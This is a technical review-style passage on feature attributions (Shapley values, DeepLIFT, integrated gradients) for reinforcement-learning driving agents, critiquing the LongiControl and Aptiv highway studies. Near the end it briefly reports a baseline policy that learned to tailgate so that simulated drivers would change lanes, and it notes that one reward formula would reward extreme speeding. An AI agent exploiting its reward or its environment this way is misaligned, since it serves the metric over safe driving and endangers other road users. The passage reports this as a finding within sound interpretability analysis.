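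They then tested Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. In all three, the network for $v(S)$ settled after 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the network for the credits after 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number of states may have made so little difference because a trained agent visits only a small part of a large state space. No exact values exist for games of this size, so although training settled, the result doesn't show whether the credits are right. In one position from the largest game the credits looked sensible, with most of the weight on recent informative guesses and almost none on the empty rows of the board.

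A variant drops the network for $v(S)$. At each training step, it draws a single visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output in that state as a noisy estimate of the average. The noise averages out over many steps. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

The variant may find no matching state to draw when applied to a highway policy, because two recorded highway states will almost never share a speed of exactly 27.31 metres per second. Board games do not have this problem; many Mastermind positions, for example, share the same first guess. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge for their method in general, because recorded experience covers them only thinly, and suggest training another model to generate plausible matching states. Their experiments use only discrete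 actions and include no driving task or tests with human users. Conditional Shapley values for a state like HighwayEnv's therefore look feasible in principle, but the published accuracy figures come from games and grids.

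## A speed controller explained along a whole drive

The speed controller with the credits of +1.45 and −0.78 comes from a 2021 paper by Liessner and colleagues, an early study of SHAP on a driving policy. They computed credits for every time step of a test drive, which shows how each input's influence changes along the road. The agent has only seven inputs and one output, so its credits are fairly easy to check.

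### The task and the agent

*LongiControl*, by Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, describes the simulator, in which one electric car drives on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The limits range from 20 to 100 km/h. Consecutive limits are at least 100 metres apart and differ by at most 40 km/h. The agent makes ten decisions per second. Its action is a pedal position from −1 to +1. At 0 the car coasts and loses speed, so holding a speed requires a positive action.

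The seven state features are the car's speed, its acceleration in the previous step, the current limit, the speeds of the next two limits, and the distances to them. The agent observes an upcoming limit only within 150 metres of it.

The reward consists of four penalties:

$$r_t = -\frac{|v - v_{\text{lim}}|}{v_{\text{lim}}} - 0.5\,\hat E - \frac{|a - a_{\text{prev}}|}{\Delta t} - \mathbb{1}[v > v_{\text{lim}}]$$

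The four reward terms penalise deviation from the speed limit, energy use, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and speeding. Without the first term, the car would stand still, since that uses the least energy. But the first term penalises driving 5 km/h too fast as much as driving 5 km/h too slow, and an agent that Dohmen and colleagues trained on it alone broke the speed limits. Adding the speeding penalty stopped this, and the other two terms made the driving smoother and more energy-efficient.

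Liessner and colleagues trained their agent with DDPG, using two layers of 256 neurons in both the actor and the critic and a discount factor of 0.995. At 21.7 metres per second, the car covers the 150 metres it can see ahead in about 69 steps, and a penalty that far ahead keeps about 71 per cent of its value. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to slow down before it reaches a lower speed limit.

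LongiControl has no other cars. Dohmen and colleagues argue that a vehicle ahead amounts to one more speed limit, which depends on the gap and the difference in speed. That may be good enough for training, but the agent never receives a gap or another car's speed, so we can't learn anything from its credits about following, overtaking or merging. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a SHAP study by Cui and colleagues in which the agent does follow another car, and its five inputs include the distance to that car and its velocity.

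### From a trained agent to a coloured diagram

The method of Liessner and colleagues has four steps. First, they train the agent in the usual way. Second, they let it drive a new route and record the states and actions. They avoid random test inputs because these could contain combinations that never occurred in training. Third, they compute SHAP values for the actor network alone.

The last step produces an RL-SHAP diagram, which plots each input as a curve along the route and colours every point by that input's credit. Red means the input raises the action, blue means it lowers it, and grey means it makes little difference. The colour scale covers −1 to 1, the range of the action, so a credit of 1.45 probably looks the same as a credit of 1.

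### Credits from a network's internal activations

For the third step, Liessner and colleagues cite DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT runs the network on the present state and on a reference state, and records how much each neuron's activation (the number it passes to the next layer) differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output and divides each difference among the neurons or inputs that fed into it.

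A single neuron computes $\max(0,\ \text{limit} - \text{speed})$. In the reference state the limit is 15 and the speed 17, so the difference is −2 and the output is 0. In the present state the limit is 33 and the speed 22, so the difference and the output are both 11. The difference has risen by 13, with the limit contributing +18 and the speed −5. The output has risen by only 11, so DeepLIFT's *Rescale* rule multiplies both contributions by 11/13. The limit gets 15.2 and the speed −4.2, which add up to 11.

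Dividing a credit by the change in the input gives a multiplier $m$, the credit per unit of change. Multipliers combine across layers much as derivatives do in the chain rule:

$$m_{x_i \to y} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to h_j}\, m_{h_j \to y}$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, the $h_j$ are the neurons of a hidden layer and $y$ is the output. One backward pass computes the credit of every input relative to one reference.

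The SHAP version, Deep SHAP, averages these credits over many reference states, the *background data*. According to SHAP's documentation, the credits add up to the present output minus the base value, which is the average output over the background data. The actor always needs seven numbers as input, so it can't select an action for an unknown state, although Liessner and colleagues describe the base value as such an action. They built their explainer from the states of the test drive, so their base value of 0.08 is presumably the average action on that drive. A slightly positive average makes sense because the agent has to press the accelerator to hold the car's speed. With background data from another route, the same agent could have a different base value and different credits for the same decision.

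Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive it by assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased. The error can be large. For the minimum of two numbers, the earlier model of two caps on a car's speed, Shapley values split the credit evenly, but Shrikumar and colleagues show that the Rescale rule gives all of it to the smaller number. They propose another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. Liessner and colleagues don't say which rule they used.

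Liessner and colleagues could have computed exact Shapley values instead of approximating them. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so the exact values against a given reference state need at most 128 runs of a small network. But the exact calculation mixes values from two states, which can produce the combinations of inputs they wanted to avoid, ones that the network was not trained on. DeepLIFT runs the network only on states that really occurred.

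### The decision at 270 metres

Liessner and colleagues report the credits for one moment of the drive, 270 metres from the start. The speed limit had risen to 33.3 metres per second about 20 metres earlier, and the car was travelling at 21.7. They give individual credits for three inputs, and the combined credit of the other four can be found by subtraction.

| Input | Value | Credit | Running total |
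|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | | 0.08 |
| Own speed | 21.7 m/s | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Previous acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| Current limit | 33.3 m/s | +1.45 | 0.84 |
| Speeds of the next two limits, distances to them | 33.3 and 33.3 m/s, 150 and 150 m | +0.16 together | 1.00 |

Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent accelerates fully mainly because of the high limit.

The −0.78 for speed looks wrong at first. The car was 11.6 metres per second below the limit, so its low speed ought to be a reason to accelerate. The explanation lies in what SHAP compares the speed with. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of feature $i$ as

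$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The formula compares the car's speed with its average speed in the background data, and the current limit doesn't enter into it.

A made-up policy sets its action to $0.08 \times (\text{limit} - \text{speed})$. On a drive where the limit averages 17 metres per second and the speed averages 14, its base value is 0.24. At 270 metres, the limit's credit is $0.08 \times (33.3 - 17) = 1.30$ and the speed's credit is $-0.08 \times (21.7 - 14) = -0.62$. Adding these to the base value gives 0.93, close to full acceleration. The signs match the published ones, although this policy accelerates only when the car is below the limit. The speed gets a negative credit because 21.7 is above the drive's average.

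The same decision can also be compared with a car already doing 33.3 under the same limit. The made-up policy's action there is 0, so the whole 0.93 is attributed to the car's lower speed and none to the limit. "The car accelerated because the limit was high" is true relative to the average of the drive. Most drivers would probably say that the car accelerated because it was well below the limit, which is the explanation given by the comparison with the faster car.

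The speed limit in this example, 33.3 metres per second, is 120 km/h, but the highest limit that Dohmen and colleagues list is 100 km/h. If the agent trained only on the listed limits, the study's most detailed explanation is of a decision outside the agent's training range. Liessner and colleagues don't comment on this.

### Reading the whole drive

The full diagram covers a little over 800 metres. In the first 70 metres, the speed curve is red because the car's low speed raises the action. The red fades to grey as the car approaches the limit. When the limit jumps at about 250 metres, the curve for the current limit turns red. Around 300 metres, a lower limit has come into range, and the curve for the distance to it turns blue. Liessner and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in the action there to this distance. The agent thus begins to ease off while the current limit still allows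 33.3, as a driver looking ahead would.

The previous acceleration has a smaller effect. If the car was already accelerating, this input raises the action further. Liessner and colleagues attribute this to the jerk penalty, which lowers the reward when acceleration changes suddenly. This is plausible, and they could have tested it by training a second agent without the penalty and checking whether the effect disappeared.

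Two of their other readings are weaker. They infer that the agent tries to keep a particular average speed, because speed gets blue values when it is high and red values when it is low. But the made-up policy above would give the same pattern, although it has no target speed apart from the limit. Its speed credit changes sign at 14 metres per second, the average of the drive, because of the choice of background data.

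They also find that the curves for the second limit are mostly grey, and infer that this information seems less important to the agent. But on the test route, two changes of limit were never within 150 metres of the car at once, so the distance to the second one stayed at 150 throughout. DeepLIFT calculates an input's credit by multiplying its difference from the reference by a multiplier. If the background data came from this drive, the difference for this distance was always zero, so its credit was zero too. The curve would then be grey even if the agent would react strongly to a second limit at 120 metres.

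The comparison with expert knowledge was informal. Liessner and colleagues concluded from the coloured curves that some domain knowledge is enough to explain the contributions logically. They also say they would have been worried by an agent whose action increased when its speed was already very high. They did not write down their expectations before computing the credits, and they did not test the diagram on an agent with a known fault. I think the early easing-off before a lower limit is the best evidence in the study, since it agrees with both the reward and the recorded action. The rest mostly shows that people who know the task can find a sensible explanation for the colours.

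### Two inputs with the same information

When no second speed-limit change is in range, LongiControl sets the second limit's speed equal to the first. No second change was in range at any point in the test drive, so two of the seven inputs were always equal.

Suppose the action responds linearly to these two speeds, and both are 10 metres per second above their average. The table shows three policies whose responses to the two inputs add up to 0.03 per metre per second. All three drive the test route identically. Deep SHAP approximates the marginal treatment, which ignores that each input can be inferred from the other.

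| Response to first, second limit (per m/s) | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0 | 0.30, 0 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| 0.015, 0.015 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| 0.05, −0.02 | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.15, 0.15 |

The marginal credits describe each network correctly, but the differences between the networks have no effect on this drive. In the bottom row, an engineer would see one input credited with raising acceleration and the other with lowering it, although both inputs have the same value. The two inputs' conditional credits are equal in every row. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) derives the same halving for any two fully correlated features. The halving makes each feature look half as important as the information they share.

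Training has little effect on how the network divides its response between the two inputs. Whenever the inputs are equal, gradient descent changes their first-layer weights by the same amount, so any difference between the weights set by the random starting values remains. The agent can learn to tell the inputs apart only when both changes of limit are in range, which happens at most in the last 50 metres before the first change, because limits are at least 100 metres apart. Two agents with different random starting values could therefore drive almost identically and still produce different colours for these two curves.

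A duplicate can also shift credit to unrelated inputs. In the earlier braking example, closeness and closing speed each had a Shapley value of 0.1. Suppose the state contains closing speed twice, and knowing either copy reveals the other. Closeness then gets 0.133 and each copy gets 0.033, so the total credit for closing speed falls by a third, to 0.067. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses a variant that drops the requirement of equal credit for equal contributions. An input derived from another then gets zero, and the other credits stay the same. This variant would suit LongiControl, where the program fills in the second limit's speed from the first.

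The decision at 270 metres has the same problem on a larger scale. Both distances are at their maximum of 150 metres, and the current limit and the next two limits are all 33.3, so three inputs contain the same information. The +1.45 is the credit of only one of them. A simple remedy is to add the credits of all five inputs that describe limits, which gives about +1.61. For a linear policy, this sum doesn't depend on how the network divides its response among the duplicate inputs, but for a real network it is safer to treat the five inputs as a single player when computing the Shapley values.

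## How Aptiv's engineers computed attributions for two highway agents

Liessner and colleagues explained an agent with seven inputs on a drive of about 800 metres. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk (2022), two engineers at the car-parts supplier Aptiv, later examined two agents that drive in multi-lane traffic, each with well over a hundred inputs. In *Attributation analysis of reinforcement learning-based highway driver*, they computed integrated gradients for thousands of states and used statistical tests to look for patterns.

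### Two agents in one car

The first agent chooses manoeuvres and the second controls the car's acceleration. The manoeuvre agent has six actions: follow the lane, prepare for a lane change to the left or right, change lane to the left or right, and abort. Pankiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Prediction model of an autonomous vehicle’s behavior, based on Artificial Intelligence methods* (2023), describes how the car carries them out. Preparing keeps the car in its lane and switches on the indicator, which may persuade another driver to make room. For a lane change, a separate program plans a path to the centre of the next lane. Aborting returns the car to its original lane.

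When the manoeuvre agent chooses to follow the lane, the cruise-control agent sets the acceleration. In the thesis's main environment, outputs from −1 to +1 map to accelerations from −3.5 to +1.5 metres per second squared. If the cruise-control agent used the same scale, an output of 0 meant gentle braking, and a credit of 0.1 corresponded to 0.25 metres per second squared.

Both agents receive data about the ego vehicle, the vehicles around it and the road. The cruise-control agent's ego data are speed, speed as a fraction of the limit, acceleration and the last action. The manoeuvre agent also receives the car's sideways position, velocity and acceleration, its angle to the lane, and two flags that indicate whether a lane change to the left or right is safe. Nine numbers describe each surrounding vehicle: its distance, velocity and acceleration along and across the road, and its angle,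 width and length. The road data cover up to six lane markings. In a draft from September 2022, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk reported a total of 372 numbers for the manoeuvre agent and 162 for the cruise-control agent.

The networks are fully connected and nearly identical. Each uses the same layers to encode every surrounding vehicle, combines the result with the ego and road data, and passes everything through three residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added back to their output. The cruise-control network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The spread is a trained number that doesn't depend on the state, so credits for the mean cover all of the inputs' influence. The manoeuvre network scores each manoeuvre, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

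### Rewards and training

According to Pankiewicz, the cruise-control agent's reward at each step is

$$r = 0.07\,c^2 - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.0001\,|j| - 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{too close}] - 10\,\mathbb{1}[\text{crash or above 45 m/s}]$$

where $a$ is acceleration and $j$ is jerk. The speed score $c$ is 1 at the speed limit. It falls in proportion to the shortfall below the limit, and three times as fast above it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared costs 0.08, slightly more than the 0.07 that the agent earns for driving at the limit. Unlike the HighwayEnv reward, this one penalises short gaps directly, so the engineers had good reason to expect credit for the distance to the car ahead.

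Because the first term squares $c$, the formula rewards extreme speeding unless the program cuts off negative values of $c$. The value of $c$ is negative when the agent drives more than a third above the limit, but its square is positive. With a limit of 25 metres per second, driving at 45 gives $c = -1.4$ and a speed reward of 0.137, nearly twice the reward for obeying the limit.

The manoeuvre agent receives a reward of up to 0.03 per step for its speed and 0.07 while passing a slower car on its right. The reward for passing is thus more than twice the reward for driving at the speed limit. The agent loses 0.03 whenever it could move to the right lane, 0.01 in some situations where traffic on its right is faster, and 1 for a collision. Tiny penalties also discourage braking and switching between manoeuvres.

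Pankiewicz and his co-author trained both agents with PPO for more than 30 million steps in the TrafficAI simulator. The company Simteract developed TrafficAI and then adapted it with Aptiv, according to *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving* (Orłowski, 2023), an Aptiv colleague's thesis on a related manoeuvre planner. The other cars in TrafficAI react to the ego vehicle, and their drivers can range from beginners to aggressive ones. Orłowski's planner received perfect information about all road users, which he calls unrealistic for real sensors.

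The engineers kept the version with the highest average reward from each training run, which came at 22 million steps for the manoeuvre agent and 20 million for the cruise-control agent. Before computing attributions, they also checked that the agents drove sensibly in simple scripted scenarios. In one of these, the ego vehicle starts behind a slow car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. Early in training, the manoeuvre agent followed the slow car. It later learned to move to the leftmost lane and, near the end, to return to the right after overtaking.

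### A safety rule outside the network

The network alone does not determine what the manoeuvre agent can do. Before the softmax, a mask removes every manoeuvre that is unsafe under *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The rules formalise common-sense driving, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. For the gap to the car in front, the Pankiewicz thesis gives the minimum safe distance as

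$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as possible, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. In the scene from the first section, the ego vehicle drives at 28 metres per second behind a car doing 22. With made-up but plausible values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 1.5 metres per second squared for the acceleration, and 4 and 8 metres per second squared for the rear and front cars' braking, the minimum distance is about 87 metres, so the actual gap of 30 metres is much too short.

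The mask can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent has only three manoeuvres to choose from, and the network gives a score of 2 to changing left, 1 to following the lane and 0.5 to preparing for a change. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If a car in the left lane makes the change unsafe, the mask removes that option, and the probability of following the lane rises from 0.23 to 0.62 even though the network's scores are the same.

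Attributions computed on the network don't explain this effect, because the mask is a yes-or-no rule computed outside the network and the network's gradients don't reflect it. A car in the left lane can be the only reason the ego vehicle stays in its lane and still receive almost no credit. The two safety flags among the inputs don't solve this problem, because their credits only show how they influence the network's scores. The mask would block an unsafe lane change even if the network ignored both flags.

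The mask also makes the baseline ambiguous. The baseline is an empty road, where no other car rules out a lane change. If the program keeps the real scene's mask throughout the calculation, changing left is still forbidden on that empty road. If it recomputes the mask on the way from the baseline to the scene, the probabilities jump at some point. Gradients don't capture this jump, so the credits no longer add up to the change in output. Pankiewicz and his co-author don't say how they handled the mask, and they don't report checking the sum.

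### Sampling the drives

After training, the manoeuvre agent drove in randomly generated traffic for 5 hours and the cruise-control agent for 3.5 hours. This produced over 240,000 steps, of which the engineers kept every tenth. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk told the journal's reviewers that they did this to avoid dependence between successive states.

Keeping every tenth step probably wasn't enough, because the kept samples seem to be only about 1.3 seconds apart on average, and traffic often changes little in that time. This spacing comes from the figures, which work out to about 0.13 seconds per step. That step length matches neither the 0.5 seconds between the agent's decisions nor the 0.05 seconds between traffic updates in the thesis's main environment. Pankiewicz also lists 22,090 samples for the manoeuvre agent alone. If these are the kept samples from its 5 hours, they are only about 0.8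 seconds apart.

If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 24,000 of them give an average only as precise as about 1,260 independent samples would. Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence are more than four times too narrow. Keeping whole drives together and comparing averages between drives would have been safer.

The 22,090 samples are also spread very unevenly across the manoeuvres. Following the lane accounts for 9,519, preparing to change left for 7,226, preparing to change right for 4,070 and aborting for 911. Changing left accounts for only 202 and changing right for 162. These lane changes interest an engineer most, but they make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and several samples may come from the same lane change.

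### Credits relative to an empty road

The engineers used Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, to compute integrated gradients for each state they kept. The baseline was a three-lane highway with no other vehicles and the ego vehicle driving at the speed limit with zero acceleration. This baseline is sensible for studying why traffic changes the agent's behaviour, but the choice also affects the results.

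When the ego vehicle drives at the speed limit, its speed as a fraction of the limit equals the baseline value and gets no credit, even if the network would react strongly to a different speed. The baseline also affects comparisons between manoeuvres. Suppose the probability of following the lane is 0.95 on the empty road and 0.90 in some scene, while the probability of changing left is 0.01 on the empty road and 0.80 in another scene. The credits must add up to −0.05 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. Features would tend to look more important for changing left because the agent rarely does it on an empty road.

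The path from the baseline to the scene may also pass through unrealistic traffic. The listed inputs don't include a marker for whether a vehicle is present. If the program represents an absent vehicle by zeros, a car 60 metres ahead appears, a tenth of the way along the path, as an object 6 metres ahead with a tenth of its real length. Training never included such an object, but the network's gradient there counts as much as its gradient in the real scene.

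The engineers then summed the credits of all surrounding vehicles for each property, such as distance or speed, and did the same for the lane markings. Summing makes hundreds of numbers manageable but hides which car mattered. If a slow car ahead adds 0.3 to the probability of changing left and a fast car in the left lane subtracts 0.3, the sum is zero, as if the agent had ignored both. The engineers acknowledge that separating the effect of the car in front would need further analysis.

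They may have summed absolute values instead, since several charts in the draft by Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk have attribution axes that start at zero. The two cars' attributions would then add up to 0.6, which would show that other vehicles mattered but not which ones or in what direction. Sums of absolute values also tend to grow with the number of cars, so distance could look more important in dense traffic even if the agent reacted to each car the same way.

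### What each test asks

The engineers used five statistical procedures and one follow-up test.

| Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One-sided t-test | Is a feature's average credit above 0.03 by more than sampling chance would explain? |
| Welch's ANOVA | Does the average credit differ between the six manoeuvres, even if the spread of the credits differs too? |
| Games-Howell test | If so, which manoeuvres differ from each other? |
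| Pearson correlation | How closely do two quantities follow a straight line? |
| Spearman correlation | Do two quantities rise and fall together, even along a curve? |
| Mutual information | How much does one quantity reveal about another, whatever the shape of the relation? |

Only features that pass the t-test go on to the analysis of variance (ANOVA). The t-test's threshold of 0.03 has no clear justification. When a reviewer asked about the constants, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk replied that their thresholds came from the documentation of Minitab, their statistics software. A software manual can justify a conventional significance level of 0.05, but not a cutoff for how much credit matters to a driving decision. If the credits for the manoeuvre agent are shares of a probability, 0.03 means three percentage points. For the cruise-control agent, on the scale given above, it means 0.075 metres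 per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. Summing over vehicles also makes the threshold easier to pass, since ten cars with credits of 0.004 each total 0.04.

The number of tests adds to the problem. After summing, the manoeuvre agent has about 24 features, so testing each for six manoeuvres takes 144 t-tests. If every true average were exactly 0.03, about seven tests would be significant by chance. The engineers mention no correction for this.

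The engineers call a correlation weak if its absolute value is below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.8, and strong above 0.8. These labels are more useful than the significance tests, because large samples make tiny effects significant. With 24,000 independent samples, a correlation of 0.013 is significant at the 0.05 level, although it accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation. With the 162 samples of changing right, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. A significant correlation for following the lane can therefore be much weaker than a non-significant one for changing lanes.

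The engineers don't always make clear which quantities they correlated. They say they compared a feature's credit with the probability of a manoeuvre, but their published tables compare the credit of one feature, speed as a fraction of the limit, with the values of the ego vehicle's features, including that same speed feature. The correlation between a feature's credit and its own value is hard to interpret. If a policy responds linearly to speed, the credit is a constant times the difference between the speed and its baseline, so its correlation with speed is exactly 1 or −1. The policy is equally sensitive at every speed, but an engineer could take the correlation to mean that speed affects the policy more or less as the car accelerates.

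The engineers reported mutual information only for the cruise-control agent, after a reviewer suggested it for nonlinear relations. It doesn't show the direction of a relation, so they still needed scatter plots to see whether higher attributions were associated with braking or accelerating.

### The method in a wider evaluation

In his thesis, Pankiewicz presents attribution as an addition to a three-stage evaluation of driving policies. The first stage runs a policy in 100 random simulated episodes. The second replays recorded drives, mainly from German highways and rural roads. The policy controls the ego vehicle, while the other cars keep their original paths. The third uses scripted situations, such as stationary vehicles blocking every lane. The measures include speed, acceleration, jerk, heavy braking, violations of the RSS distance and collisions. Attribution uses states and actions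 collected in the first stage, so it describes behaviour in simulated traffic.

The thesis reports some attribution results that the 2022 paper doesn't discuss, including credits for the two safety flags and a comparison of the manoeuvres for one feature. These results come from the same kind of analysis of the manoeuvre and cruise-control agents, with the same driving times and baseline. Pankiewicz (2024) summarises the thesis and describes the method again, but gives no new attribution results.

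Neither document applies attribution to the thesis's main product, a newer cruise-control policy. Pankiewicz trained this policy first on improved recordings of human driving, then with PPO in simulation. Its network is different, with attention layers and a memory of earlier time steps. Explaining one of its decisions would require dividing credit between the present inputs and the memory, which the 2022 method was not designed to do.

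The newer policy caused collisions in none of the replayed drives but in 26 per cent of the simulated episodes. A baseline policy trained only in simulation caused them in 21 per cent of the replays and 3 per cent of the simulated episodes. Pankiewicz suggests that the recordings lacked situations such as traffic jams, but he doesn't compare what the two policies relied on in the episodes where they crashed.

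He found one bad habit of the baseline policy by examining individual episodes. On fairly empty roads, it approached the car ahead at high speed to make it change lanes, which worked because the simulated drivers gave way. This might easily have gone unnoticed in the average credits, because a policy that tailgates on purpose has to rely heavily on the distance ahead, and an engineer would hope to see a large credit for that distance in a careful driver too.

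## What the two highway agents relied on, compared with what engineers expected

To decide whether the credits were reassuring, the Aptiv engineers compared them with what they thought a driver should pay attention to. They asked whether each correlation they picked out in the results made sense, and they also looked for correlations they thought should be strong. The second check is needed because a policy that ignores something important leaves no correlation to notice. It is also harder to pass by luck, since explaining a correlation after seeing it is much easier than predicting it.

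Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk attribute the expected values to a review by five experts. They hadn't identified whose expectations these were in the first draft of the paper, and added the source after a reviewer asked how many people the engineers had consulted. They told the reviewer that they both belonged to a team of five experts at Aptiv, apparently the same five, that had spent four years developing the driving module and designing its requirements.

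The five engineers knew what the module was supposed to do, but they weren't independent judges of it. If they overlooked something when they designed the reward, they could easily overlook it again when they listed what a driver should attend to. They also published no individual answers or expected numbers, so readers can't tell how much the five agreed or how close a result had to come to count as a match.

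### Correlation read as attention

As their main example of human-like behaviour, the engineers report that when the manoeuvre agent speeds up while following its lane, it relies less on its absolute speed and more on its speed as a fraction of the limit. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk compare this to people who, while speeding up, stop thinking about speed itself and start checking whether it is legal.

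The published numbers barely support this. The car's speed and the credit for the speed fraction have a Pearson correlation of 0.024 and a Spearman correlation of 0.065. The engineers call any correlation below 0.4 weak, and a rank correlation of 0.065 accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in ranks. They reported no correlations for the credit of absolute speed and relied on scatter plots.

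Even a strong correlation would not have shown attention. For a linear policy that gives feature $i$ the weight $w_i$, the formula for integrated gradients reduces to

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x_i')$$

This follows from the formula, but the engineers did not test it. As the previous section explained for speed, such a credit correlates perfectly with the feature's own value even though the policy's sensitivity never changes. This is true whether the weight is 0.001 or 10.

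The baseline affects how a reader interprets the correlation. In the engineers' baseline, the car drives at the speed limit, so the speed fraction is 1. The table shows the credits for a made-up policy whose output rises by 0.5 for each unit of speed fraction.

| Speed as a fraction of the limit | Signed credit | Absolute credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
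| 1.2 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

One policy with constant sensitivity produces different correlations between speed and credit. The credit shrinks to zero as speed rises from 0.6 to 1.0, but the correlation with signed credits is still +1, which someone could report as attention that grows with speed. With absolute credits, the correlation is −1 for a car that stays below the speed limit, +1 for a car that stays above it, and about zero for one that spends equal time on both sides.

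*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the distance between the input and the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path between them. Only the accumulated gradients measure how strongly the policy responds to the feature, so correlating them with speed would have come closer to answering the engineers' question.

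The real agents don't behave like the linear policy. The Pearson correlation between the speed fraction and its credit is only −0.125 when the agent follows the lane and 0.334 when it prepares to change left. Either the policy is far from linear, or taking absolute values has turned a straight line into a V, whose falling and rising halves partly cancel in the correlation.

The published material doesn't settle which of these happened, but absolute values seem more likely. The formula in the Pankiewicz thesis gives signed credits, and the text never mentions absolute values. But one of the plots whose credit axes start at zero shows the credit for the car's own acceleration, measured against a baseline of zero acceleration, and it includes scenes where the car brakes and scenes where it accelerates. Signed credits from a roughly linear policy would have been negative in some of those scenes.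 The t-test is also evidence for absolute values, because it checks only whether a feature's mean credit exceeds 0.03. With signed credits, a feature that strongly discouraged a manoeuvre would fail that test and be dropped from the analysis.

### Lane changes and the baseline

The credit assigned to the car's distance from the centre of its lane clearly matches expectations. It is much higher for lane changes than for lane following or aborting, where any credit above zero appears as an outlier in the plots. The engineers take this as evidence that the network works as intended, at least in this respect.

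The choice of baseline could produce most of this pattern. The baseline car presumably drives in the middle of its lane. A car that follows its lane does too, so its distance from the centre gets almost no credit. A car halfway through a lane change is far from the centre, so the attribution method will give that distance sizeable credit if the policy responds to it. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) describes a general form of this bias, in which methods with a constant baseline may overestimate features far from the baseline and underestimate features close to it, even important ones.

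The low credits for aborting are harder to explain this way, since a car that aborts partway through a lane change is also far from the lane centre. But the agent may often have chosen to abort while still in its lane. The data contain more than twice as many samples of aborting as of changing lane.

The thesis reports a similar result for the speed fraction, whose mean credit is 0.25 for changing left, 0.07 for preparing to change left, 0.02 for changing right and below 0.01 for the other manoeuvres. Pankiewicz concludes that the agent has connected the driver's preset speed with the actions that let it go faster. This is plausible, because the agent is rewarded for both speed and passing. However, a car that moves left is often stuck behind a slower one, so its speed is well below the limit and far from the baseline. Comparing the manoeuvres only in scenes where the car drives at, say,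 80 per cent of the limit would show whether the difference remains.

The inputs include one safety flag for left lane changes and one for right. Pankiewicz also reports that each flag gets more credit when the agent changes lanes in the opposite direction, which he finds counterintuitive.

The safety mask and the baseline could together produce this result. The mask removes unsafe lane changes, so the left flag is on whenever the agent changes left. If the baseline car is in the middle lane of its empty three-lane road, its left flag is also on, and a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero credit. When the agent changes right, the left flag is sometimes off, so it can receive credit. The same reasoning applies to the right flag, with the directions reversed. This explanation is a deduction, because the thesis doesn't specify which lane the baseline car is in.

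*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that credits cannot reflect anything that the scene and the baseline share. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a valid input may have the same value as the placeholder for a missing one. The flags could therefore matter a great deal to the policy and still get no credit in the samples where an engineer would first look for it. Repeating the calculation with both flags off in the baseline would test this.

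The strongest correlations in the published tables also come from lane changes, and the engineers don't interpret them. The table lists correlations between the credit for the speed fraction and four other inputs, with the Pearson value first and the Spearman value second.

| Input | Changing left | Changing right |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | −0.862, −0.681 | −0.707, −0.823 |
| Sideways velocity | −0.915, −0.706 | −0.677, −0.775 |
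| Angle to the lane | −0.893, −0.696 | −0.668, −0.753 |
| Speed | 0.040, 0.114 | 0.255, 0.076 |

The sideways position, sideways velocity and angle change together as a car crosses into the next lane, so the first three rows probably describe one pattern. If leftward values are positive, one explanation fits the left changes but not the right ones. A low speed gives the agent a reason to start the change, and once the car is moving sideways, that movement explains why it continues, so the credit for speed should fall as the car moves over. The three values rise during a left change, which predicts the negative correlation in the table. But they fall during a right change, which predicts a positive correlation, and the table has a strong negative one. Either the explanation is wrong or the program uses a different sign convention.

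An engineer who looked only at the lane changes to the left would probably have recorded another match with human intuition. The first direction of the check was supposed to start from strong correlations, yet the engineers discussed the correlation of 0.065 for lane following and did not discuss these values of up to 0.9.

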